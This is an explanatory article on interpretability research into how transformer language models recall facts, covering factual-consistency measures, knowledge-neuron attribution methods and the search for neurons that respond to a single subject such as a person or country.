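# Subject-knowledge neurons and their activation to keep language model answers factually consistent

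## How a language model recalls a fact, and what factual consistency means

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text. After training on enough writing, it completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" without consulting a document, so its numerical weights hold the fact in some form. Researchers call such facts the model's parametric knowledge. Some units inside these models, called subject-knowledge neurons, respond to one subject, such as Ireland or Barack Obama, regardless of which question is asked about it. If such a neuron helps retrieve what the weights hold about Ireland, switching it on might make the model give the same answer however the question is worded. Whether this would work depends on how the model recalls facts and on what counts as the same answer.

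Here, "subject" means the entity that a fact is about, except where the text says it means a field of study. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), in which Ireland is the subject. The distinction matters because a neuron that responds to Ireland is different from one that responds to questions about a whole field, such as biology.

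### Tokens, layers and neurons

Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model on which much of this research rests, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea comes out as four of them (Piet, ro, Men, nea). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position has a name of its own, the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds two updates:

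new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

Attention carries information between positions. Each layer has multiple attention heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, but not later ones, then copies in a weighted mix of their information. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the "feed-forward layer") processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

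The neurons that matter here sit in the MLP. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described each one as a pair of vectors, a key **k** and a value **v**. The layer multiplies the incoming vector **x** with the key, and a simple function *f* turns the result into a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its value vector to the output, scaled by that number. Summed over all the neurons in the layer, and leaving out constant terms:

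MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

An MLP neuron is therefore a detector with a fixed output, **v**. Doubling the neuron's activation or setting it to zero changes how much of **v** enters the residual stream, but not **v** itself. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer with the same formula.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the keys detect patterns that people can recognise. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one repeated pattern for every neuron. One neuron in layer 6 responded to military passages ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Lower layers mostly matched surface wording, and upper layers mostly matched topics. The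 main examples are phrases and themes rather than individual people or countries, so the experiment does not by itself show that a neuron can represent Ireland.

It also gives a reason to be careful about attributing a layer's output to single neurons. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once. In at least about 68% of cases, the token that scored highest in the layer's total output was not the highest-scoring token for any individual neuron in that layer. Only a few neurons dominated their layer's output.

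### From "Ireland" to "Dublin"

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) described how models recall facts, and later research usually starts from their account. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers), each on about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly.

In "The capital of Ireland is", recall begins at the token "Ireland". With a longer name, it begins at the name's last token, the only one that can attend to all the others. Over the early and middle layers, the vector at this position comes to encode attributes of the subject. Geva and colleagues showed this by converting the vector at intermediate layers into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. For "Joe Montana", the top tokens included NFL, football and quarterback. They then compared the top 50 tokens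 with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, and in the upper layers close to half matched. These attributes come mainly from the MLPs. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP updates cut the matching share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

Meanwhile, attention carries the relation, in this case that the question concerns a capital, to "is", the last word of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer. When the experimenters blocked the final position from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and the layers where blocking had the most effect were higher. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the subject's information does. This order held whether the subject or the relation came first in the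 prompt.

The last step is extraction, in which attention heads in the upper layers take the relevant attribute from the many held in the vector at "Ireland" and add it to the vector at "is". In GPT-2, for 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention update to the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top token, against 31.3% for the MLP updates. The heads do select the attribute, since before extraction it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. Extraction also depends on the earlier enrichment step. When the experimenters gave the heads an earlier, less enriched version of the subject vector, extraction rates dropped by up to half.

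This evidence makes the MLPs at the last subject token a plausible place for subject neurons to work, but it comes from two old models of one lineage. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLPs played the key role in storing facts in GPT-style models, while models based on Alibaba's Qwen stored factual associations more in the attention modules. The results of a neuron experiment on one family may therefore not apply to another.

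### Why more "Ireland" need not mean "Dublin"

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) examines individual attention heads, mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, and finds that recall is messier than the three-step account suggests, in which the relation selects one attribute and the others are not extracted. Because the residual stream is a sum, the paper's method can split a final logit into the contributions of separate components, and split a head's contribution further by the token it came from.

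Some attention heads draw almost entirely on the subject. They raise the scores of the subject's attributes whether or not the question calls for them. On a prompt asking which country Michael Jordan is from, for example, a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads draw almost entirely on the relation, and they raise the scores of many countries, or many sports, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the final position behave much like relation heads, raising the scores of a whole category of answers without favouring the correct one. Most of these contributions could not pick out the correct answer alone. The correct answer wins because it is true of the subject and also fits the relation, so both kinds of contribution add to its score.

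Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is asked for the capital of Ireland. The subject signal adds 3 points to "Dublin" and 3.5 to "euro", both attributes of Ireland, and the relation signal adds 2 points to every capital city. "Dublin" then has 5 points, "euro" 3.5 and "Paris" 2, so the model answers correctly. If the subject signal becomes five times as strong, "Dublin" rises to 17 and "euro" to 17.5, and the answer is wrong. The stronger signal widens the lead of "Dublin" over "Paris" but puts "euro" ahead of both. If recall is additive, then, a stronger subject signal alone will not select the right attribute, and one that is too strong can outweigh the relation signal.

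This prediction is an inference from the account, since Chughtai and colleagues measured contributions and did not amplify the subject signal. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted a prompt as answered correctly if the right attribute was among the top ten tokens. Real models are also more complicated than a sum of two terms. The mixed heads already favour the correct attribute to some extent, and how strongly a subject head attends to the subject can depend on the relation. Still, the prediction is specific enough to test, by amplifying a neuron for Ireland and checking whether "euro" overtakes "Dublin".

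### What counts as consistent

A model is factually consistent if it gives the same factual answer to questions that mean the same. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, gave the idea its standard measure. For one fact, take *n* phrasings, compare the answers in all n(n−1)/2 pairs, and report the share of pairs that agree. Truth does not enter into it. Four phrasings of a question about the capital of France show how far accuracy and consistency can come apart:

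| Answers to the four phrasings | Accuracy | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, Paris, Paris, Lyon | 75% | 3 of 6 |
| Paris, Paris, Lyon, Lyon | 50% | 2 of 6 |
| Paris, Paris, Lyon, Marseille | 50% | 1 of 6 |
| Lyon, Lyon, Lyon, Lyon | 0% | 6 of 6 |

One wrong answer in four lowers accuracy by a quarter and agreement between pairs of answers by half. Raising consistency does not necessarily improve accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a perfect consistency score, as the bottom row shows. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always names the most common object for a relation, and it was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. They therefore also reported a stricter figure, the share of facts that a model gets right in every phrasing. BERT-large, a leading model of its day, had 48.1% accuracy on the standard phrasing and 61.1% agreement between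 pairs, but got only 29.5% of facts right in every phrasing. Those scores are now out of date, but the stricter figure is still the right one for judging claims that an intervention has made a model reliable.

A model can give different answers to the same question without being inconsistent. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names each of them once has not contradicted itself, and Elazar and colleagues left relations with several correct answers out of their measure. The comparison also shouldn't require answers to match word for word. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Llama models produced identical text across different sampling settings only 34% of the time, while the verdict on their answers agreed 85% of the time.

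"Factually consistent" is also an established term for a summary that agrees with the document it summarises, even if the summary repeats the document's errors. When a model answers from parametric knowledge, there is no document to check against, so its answers are compared with each other.

### How often wording still changes the answer

Newer models still have this problem, although its size depends heavily on how it is measured. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks and kept only rewordings that passed two separate checks for equal meaning. They tested 13 models with random sampling switched off, so that any change in an answer had to come from the wording. Average accuracy hardly changed, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3%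 on the original wording and 38.4% when the majority verdict over all wordings counted. Yet the majority verdict differed from the verdict on the original wording for 13.9% of the questions, and the verdicts were not all the same for 29.7%.

That study labelled answers "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted" and judged consistency by these labels. Two different wrong answers, such as Lyon and Marseille, would therefore count as consistent, so the measure misses real contradictions. It also counts a model as inconsistent if it answers wrongly once and declines once, although the model has given only one answer.

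In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make another model fail. They tested the paraphrases only on questions that the target model had first answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a set of one-fact questions, GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of these questions when given a single paraphrase, and on 26.0% it failed for at least one of five paraphrases. The corresponding figures for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B were 36.8% and 73.7%. Because the paraphrases were written to cause failures, these figures are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use. They also depend on a language model's judgement that the paraphrase and the original question were equivalent. GPT-5 was the newest model tested and has since been succeeded by newer ones.

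*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 98.9% accuracy for GPT-5.4 but only 86.6% consistency across families of reformulated logic questions. Most of the inconsistency came from logical rewrites. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.7% when the testers put a sentence into the passive voice, but 72.4% when they replaced a statement with its contrapositive (from "if A then B" to "if not B then not A"). Logic puzzles are a poor guide to recalling an obscure birthplace, so these results don't show how consistently the newest models recall facts.

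To fix the problem from inside the model, it matters most whether the model already stored the fact. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered at least one rewording correctly after failing on the original question, and for some models this added up to 30% of the questions. They take this as a sign that the models store the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses nearly the same test for "accessible" knowledge, and found that about ten variants of a question gave nearly the same result as the full pool. One correct answer in ten tries can also be a lucky guess, so the test gives something like an upper limit on how much the model knows.

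Ordinary training can close part of the gap. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their difficult paraphrases, then tested it on SimpleQuestions with up to eight rewordings per question. The share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The model had gained no facts but more reliably recalled those it had. Advocates of activating neurons want the same improvement without retraining, so this result is a baseline for their methods.

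Some evidence links inconsistent answers to unstable internal representations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, varied the phrasing, format, context and language of questions and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. They analysed only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. In Qwen2.5-7B, questions whose vectors stayed close to the original had 83.8% accuracy under a type of variation not used to measure stability, compared with 66.3% for questions whose vectors drifted. The benchmark mixes facts with mathematics, and the finding is a correlation, so a well-learned fact could produce both the stable vector and the stable answer. The model has also already combined the subject and relation by the last token, so the drift could have come from either.

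## Finding the neurons that express a single fact

Many neurons are active on any input, so a high activation doesn't show that a neuron helped to produce "Dublin". Researchers therefore use attribution, which scores each neuron by how much it contributed to the probability of an answer. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used attribution to identify what they called knowledge neurons, MLP neurons that are each tied to the expression of one fact. Most later work on finding facts inside language models adapts their method or responds to it.

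Dai and colleagues worked with BERT-base, which is smaller than BERT-large and has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in all. BERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so the question about Ireland becomes "The capital of Ireland is ___". They examined the neurons only at the position of the blank, where the model predicts its answer. In the GPT-style models that Geva and colleagues studied, a subject's attributes build up at the last token of its name. The choice of position affects what kind of neuron a search can find.

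### Scoring a neuron by its effect on the answer

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the answer's probability changes when the neuron's activation changes very slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) showed why this can fail in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though reducing it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A neuron that matters to the answer can also score zero if it is already so active that a slight change in its activation doesn't affect the answer's probability.

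Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the whole path from a baseline to the actual value. Dai and colleagues took zero as the baseline and the neuron's normal activation, w̄, as the end point:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄)/∂w] dα

P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has a fraction α of its normal activation. In practice, they replaced the integral with a sum over 20 equal steps:

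Attr(w) ≈ (w̄/20) Σₖ ∂P(kw̄/20)/∂w, for k = 1 to 20

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on "The capital of Ireland is ___", and the sum uses four steps. At activations of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the gradients of the probability of "Dublin" are 0.02, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02. The score is (2/4) × (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.02) = 0.10, so the neuron accounts for about 10 percentage points of the probability of "Dublin". Multiplying the activation by the final gradient alone would give only 0.04, because the probability has begun to level off by an activation of 2.

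If only one neuron varies, the exact integral equals how much the answer's probability would fall if that neuron were set to zero. Dai and colleagues took an average of 13.3 seconds to find the neurons for a fact with nine prompts, which is too little time to run the model 20 times for each of 36,864 neurons. They presumably varied many neurons together, in which case each score estimates one neuron's share of their combined effect.

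A neuron that handles grammar or a particular word in the prompt can also score highly. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues tested several paraphrased prompts for each fact. In each prompt, a neuron passed if it scored more than 0.2 times the highest score, and they kept only the neurons that passed in more than 70% of the prompts. If the best neuron in the example scored 0.30, the cut-off would be 0.06 and the neuron with 0.10 would pass. With nine prompts, it would have to pass in at least seven.

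They started at 70% and, for each relation, adjusted the threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average of 4.13 is therefore largely a result of the procedure and only weak evidence that a fact depends on just four neurons. The filter also discards neurons that matter under some phrasings but not others, so it can't show how much the neurons vary with wording.

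### Turning the neurons off and up

The experiment covered 27,738 facts from 34 relations. The prompts came from the paraphrases that Elazar and colleagues had collected to measure consistency, with an average of 8.63 templates per relation. Most of the neurons the search found were in BERT's top layers.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues applied the same filter to the most active neurons. Zeroing those lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. Attribution therefore found neurons with a real effect on the answer, while a search for high activation missed them.

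Both changes are relative. If "Dublin" has a probability of 20%, an increase of 31.17% raises it to about 26%, not 51%. If "Belfast" has 40%, the model will still answer "Belfast" unless its probability falls below that of "Dublin". Similarly, an answer with a probability of 60% falls to about 43% when its neurons are off, and may well remain the most probable. The averages therefore don't show how many answers changed, or whether the answers to different phrasings agreed more often afterwards.

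Other tests suggest that editing these neurons often leaves the model's answer unchanged. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the search to grammar and found a neuron in BERT for plural words such as "these" and "those". Setting that neuron to zero clearly lowered the probability of plural words, but editing such neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

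The plural neuron also affected "scattered", a word that often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that such neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Other researchers question whether the neuron is the right unit to study. One alternative is the feature, a direction in a model's activations that a trained decomposition picks out. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports that features influence the expression of facts more strongly than neurons do.

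Dai and colleagues changed answers more directly by rewriting what the neurons add to the residual stream. For ten facts per relation, they subtracted the old answer's vector from the value vectors of about four neurons and added eight times the vector of a new answer. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. This edit changes the model's weights to replace a fact it already had, whereas amplification leaves the value vectors as they are.

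### Why these are not subject neurons

If a neuron found by this search responded to Ireland in general, it would be active in any text about Ireland. To test this, Dai and colleagues collected passages from the web for each fact. Up to ten named both the subject and the object, and up to ten more named the subject but not necessarily the object. They blanked out the object in the first group and a random word in the second. A third group consisted of randomly chosen prompts.

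| Text | Mean activation of the fact's neurons |
|---|---|
| Names subject and object, object blanked out | 0.485 |
| Collected for the subject alone, random word blanked out | 0.019 |
| Random | −0.018 |

The neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) responded when the text expressed the relation between Ireland and its capital. A passage about Ireland activated them hardly more than a passage about anything else, and naming both Ireland and Dublin wasn't always enough. Their average activation was 5.77 on a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, but −0.30 on one about enjoying Dublin as Ireland's famed city.

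This is the most important result here, although the comparison has a weakness. The blank replaces the object in the first group but a random word in the second. Dai and colleagues measured the neurons at the blank, so part of the difference may come from the kind of word the model has to predict there. A stricter control would keep Ireland and ask about another of its attributes, such as its currency, with the blank at the answer. The result rules out neurons that respond at the blank whenever Ireland appears in the text, but not subject neurons at the token "Ireland", because the search did not cover that token.

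The neurons are not perfectly specific to single facts. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, out of about four, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Some of the neurons therefore seem to be tied to the relation rather than to a single fact. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues zeroed the value vectors of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among the facts of one relation. They then measured the model's perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probability to the correct text. Zeroing the place-of-birth neurons raised perplexity by 106.6% for place of birth but only 1.1% for other relations. For work location, the increases were 141.2% and 10.1%.

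This limits how much knowledge neurons can improve consistency. Amplifying the neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) might steady the answers about the capital, but there is no reason to expect it to help with the currency or the national language, which would need their own neurons. The search also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, because the formula measures the effect on that answer's probability. A search for subject neurons has to keep the subject fixed and vary the question, as the later stability score does.

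### Value and query neurons in generative models

BERT reads the text on both sides of a blank, and Dai and colleagues used only answers of a single word. Current chatbots generate text from left to right, and they have far more neurons: Llama-7B, a model from Meta, has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP neurons each. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, developed a cheaper score that avoids repeated gradient calculations. It takes the residual stream **r** just before an MLP layer adds its output, and compares the probability of the answer with and without one neuron's contribution:

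score = log p(answer | **r** + m**v**) − log p(answer | **r**)

Here m is the neuron's activation and **v** is its value vector. To get the probabilities, Yu and Ananiadou apply the model's final output step directly to the vector, skipping the layers above.

In their example, four possible tokens have logits 1, 2, 3 and 4. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises the first token's probability from 3% to 20%, so its score for that token is about 1.8. A neuron that adds 6 to the first and 4 to each of the others has the same effect, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. In both cases the fourth token remains the most probable, at 53%, so the score can be high even when the neuron doesn't change the answer.

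Yu and Ananiadou call neurons that score highly "value neurons", because they write information about the answer directly into the residual stream. A neuron in an earlier layer can contribute indirectly by activating a value neuron in a later layer. To find these "query neurons", Yu and Ananiadou calculate the inner product of an earlier neuron's output with a value neuron's key. A large inner product means the earlier neuron helps activate the later one. They also apply both scores to attention heads, splitting each head into small units that they also call neurons.

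They tested the scores on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, keeping only those where the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions. This left 3,141 sentences for Llama-7B and 1,350 for GPT2-large. For each sentence, they set the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons to zero. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large. When they instead zeroed the ten neurons with the largest activations in Llama-7B, the probability rose slightly, to 22.9%, which suggests that a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its importance, as in BERT.

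Zeroing a larger set, the top 200 attention neurons and the top 100 MLP neurons for each sentence, lowered the answer's probability by more than 99% in both models, while zeroing as many random neurons lowered it by 0.14%. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the shallower MLP layers lowered it by about 95%, compared with 1.1% for random ones. These comparisons show that the neurons matter for the answer, but not that they are specific to it, because zeroing a neuron that the model needed for every question about a capital would also lower the probability.

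Some value neurons seem to be this general. One in layer 29 of GPT2-large raises the scores of Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and other countries. Chughtai and colleagues similarly found MLPs that raise a whole category of answers together. Query neurons were less often shared between questions. In Llama-7B, an average of 14.1% of the top 300 value neurons recurred in more than half of the sentences with the same type of answer, compared with 5.2% of the top 300 query neurons.

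Yu and Ananiadou searched for MLP query neurons at every position in the prompt, including the subject, and found the important ones mostly in the shallow and middle layers. If a neuron for Ireland exists, it is more likely to be among these than among the value neurons near the output. The experiments don't show whether such a neuron exists, because they grouped questions by type of answer instead of by subject, and few of the query neurons had interpretable outputs. Yu and Ananiadou also compared their score only with other single-pass scores, so it is unclear whether it finds better neurons than integrated gradients does.

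### Neurons for a field of study

Some researchers look for neurons tied to a school subject instead of an entity. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) developed Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA) for questions whose answers are longer than one word. They rewrote each question as multiple choice and asked the model for just the letter, which gave them a single token whose probability they could trace back to neurons.

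They then applied integrated gradients with 16 steps and three prompt templates. In Llama-2-7B, their main test model, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that the layer computes from its input vector. They traced the effect of only one of these numbers.

Asking for a letter creates a new problem, because some neurons simply promote a letter. One neuron in the top layer of Llama-2-7B raises the scores of "B", "Bill" and "Bureau", and would get credit whenever the correct option was B. QRNCA therefore multiplies each neuron's attribution by a second factor:

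log(number of questions / (number of questions where the neuron passes the threshold + 1))

Among 552 questions, a neuron that passes for five of them gets a factor of about 4.5, and one that passes for 137 gets about 1.4. QRNCA also discards any neuron that passes for more than 30% of the questions. It keeps at most 20 neurons per question, and it kept an average of 12.9 for school subjects.

The 552 questions covered biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography. Chen and colleagues also used 600 questions in six languages about matters such as a person's birthplace or employer. They doubled a question's neurons and measured the average change in the probability of the correct letter, both for related questions and for questions from unrelated fields. An extended version of the paper gives the raw changes:

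| Neurons doubled in Llama-2-7B | School subjects, related | School subjects, unrelated | Languages, related | Languages, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution | +932% | +922% | +1,081% | +162% |
| QRNCA | +77% | +18% | +249% | +7% |

For school subjects, amplifying the neurons found by plain attribution, an adaptation of Dai and colleagues' method, helped with unrelated questions almost as much as with related ones. The neurons therefore had little to do with the content of the question. This failure may be mostly due to the multiple-choice format, since in the BERT experiments, where the answers were words, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. Still, it shows why an amplification experiment needs unrelated questions as a control. Without them, the 932% increase would have looked like a great success.

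Percentages this large can also mislead. A probability can't exceed 100%, so it can rise by 932% only if it starts below 10%. Questions on which the model gave the correct letter almost no chance can dominate the average. The share of answers that flipped is more informative. Doubling the QRNCA neurons flipped 12.6% of the answers on school subjects and 16.6% in the language set, and setting them to zero flipped 18.2% and 24.8%. Changing random neurons never flipped more than 0.3%. Chen and colleagues counted changes in either direction between right and wrong as flips, so these figures measure control over the answer, not improvement in accuracy.

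The neurons mapped for each school subject formed visible clusters in the middle layers, around layers 10 to 15. These clusters overlapped substantially. Any two school subjects shared between 35% and 49% of their neurons, with biology and geography sharing the most, while any two languages shared between 2% and 13%. The method also does not tie a subject's neurons to a particular entity.

Chen and colleagues also tried to answer new questions using only a field's neurons, by choosing the option whose probability was most sensitive to them. This method was 96% accurate in biology, 67% in chemistry and 89% in geography, compared with 96%, 71% and 89% when the model answered normally. However, each field had only about 20 questions, and the wrong options came from other fields, so recognising which field a term belonged to was often enough to pick the right option. The test therefore shows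 that the neurons are sensitive to a question's field, but not that they hold facts about that field.

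## Finding the neurons that respond to a subject

Researchers can search for neurons that respond to a subject by keeping its name in every prompt and changing what the prompt asks about it. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) used short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and looked for neurons that responded strongly to the name each time, which they call "entity cells". The title refers to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person. Their main test model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers of almost 19,000 MLP neurons each, or about 530,000 in all.

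This search only records activations, so it needs no correct answer, unlike Dai and colleagues' attribution, which varied only the wording of one fact. Recording activations can't by itself show that a neuron affects what the model says. To show that, experimenters have to change the neuron's activation and check whether the answers change.

### The stability score

All the prompts have the form "The [attribute] of [subject]". The 100 attributes range from age and founder to market share and legal status, so many prompts make little sense for a given subject. This doesn't matter, because the model doesn't have to complete them. Yona and colleagues read every neuron's activation at the last token of the subject's name, where information about the subject's attributes accumulates.

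The attribute has to come before the subject in the prompt, because attention can't carry information back from later tokens. "Barack Obama was born in" and "Barack Obama is married to" are identical through "Obama", so every neuron has the same activation at that word in both. In "The age of Barack Obama", the word "age" can influence the activation at "Obama". If a neuron's activation there stays steady across many attributes, the attributes have little effect on it.

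Raw activations are hard to compare, because some neurons are always more active than others. Yona and colleagues therefore ran 399 generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and calculated each neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ at the last token. They then standardised the neuron's activation *a* at the subject's name:

z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

A z of 10 means that the neuron is ten standard deviations above its usual level. The constant ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero. The stability score combines the values of z from all the prompts about one subject:

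S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate for that subject. A high score requires a mean far from zero, little variation between prompts, or both. Squaring the mean removes its sign, so a neuron that is consistently far below its usual level could also have the highest score.

Dividing by the variation causes trouble when there are only two prompts, as these invented values show:

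| Neuron | z in prompt 1 | z in prompt 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 121 |
| Weak | 3.00 | 3.01 | 3.005 | 0.005 | about 1,806 |

The strong neuron is the better candidate, but the weak one scores much higher because its two values happen to be almost equal. Yona and colleagues report using two prompts per entity and list this as a limitation, since it can make the result for a single entity unstable. They also describe the 100 attributes as the full list used in their runs, but don't explain whether they used two of these templates for each entity or all 100.

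The number of prompts strongly affects which neurons score highest. Suppose a neuron has nothing to do with the subject, and its values of z are independent random draws from a standard normal distribution. With two prompts, it has about a 0.5% chance of scoring above 121, so about 2,500 of 530,000 such neurons would score higher than the strong neuron by chance. With 100 prompts, the mean of its values would be close to 0 and their standard deviation close to 1, so its score would be close to 0, below the strong neuron's.

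Real activations aren't independent noise, and one result suggests that most of the top neurons did not rank first by luck. Yona and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, and found the same top neuron for 190 of 200 entities. If the rankings had depended on tiny differences, like the one between 3.00 and 3.01, the small changes to the weights would probably have changed many of the top neurons.

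The score also doesn't compare Obama with other people, a weakness that more prompts would not fix. The generic prompts provide the only contrast, and "The Eiffel Tower is located in" ends in an ordinary word, whereas the subject prompts end in a name. A neuron that responded to any president, or to the end of any name, could therefore have a high and steady z for Obama. If such neurons had often scored highest, many entities would share them. But the published map of 200 entities contains 197 different neurons, so the selected neurons do distinguish between the entities on the list.

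The selected neurons may still respond to entities that are not on the list. Most of them are in the first six layers, which have about 114,000 neurons in total. The model has probably learned about more people, places and works than that, so a separate neuron for each is unlikely.

### Where the neurons are

The 200 entities come from PopQA, a set of questions generated from the database Wikidata. Yona and colleagues started with countries, cities and widely known people, then filled the list with the most popular remaining entities that had at least two questions. The result has 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films and other works. Counting the entries in their map gives this distribution, with layers numbered from 0 to 27:

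| Layer | Entities whose top neuron is there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 3 | 35 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 22 | 1 |
| 27 | 1 |

Layers 0 to 5 contain 99% of the top neurons, and layers 1 and 2 alone contain about 60%. This fits the account of recall in which early MLPs enrich the subject's vector.

Yona and colleagues point out that the search covered all 28 layers, so the architecture did not force this result. The score probably contributed to it, because it divides by how much a neuron's activation varies from prompt to prompt. That variation should be smaller in the first layers, where attention has had few chances to copy the attribute into the vector at the name. But the score can't be the whole explanation, because the same search on four models from other families gave broader distributions, typically shifted towards deeper layers. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the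 same family as the original, again had its top neurons mostly in early layers.

The clearest subject neurons come from a Qwen model, yet *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that Qwen-based models store factual associations more in their attention modules. The two findings are compatible if the neurons only identify the subject. Yona and colleagues describe their neurons as access points to knowledge, which leaves open where the model stores a fact such as Dublin being Ireland's capital.

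The two exceptions in the table are "Power", in layer 22, and "Saw", in layer 27. Both titles are also everyday words, as are "It", "Up", "Lost" and "Drive" elsewhere on the list. A prompt such as "The origin of Saw" doesn't indicate that "Saw" is a film. The search may have found neurons for these words, or for one of their meanings, and it is doubtful that it found neurons for the works they name. Names such as "Barack Obama" don't have this problem.

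### Misspellings, acronyms and translations

If a neuron represents Barack Obama, it should also respond when somebody misspells his name. Yona and colleagues reran the search with altered names and checked whether the same neuron ranked first. Neuron 10,941 in layer 2 ranked first for most of the variants in spelling and phrasing they tried for Obama. Neuron 11,955 in the same layer ranked first for both the acronym FBI and the agency's full name, and neuron 231 in layer 1 ranked first for translations of "Paris" in several scripts.

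These results are good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the neurons detect one fixed string of characters. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" don't end in the same word, and the name of Paris in Chinese characters shares no letters with the English one. But each kind of change was tried on only one entity, and all three entities are very famous. A model's training data probably includes every common way of writing "Paris" many times, so the tests provide little evidence about less famous subjects, such as a small town or a minor politician.

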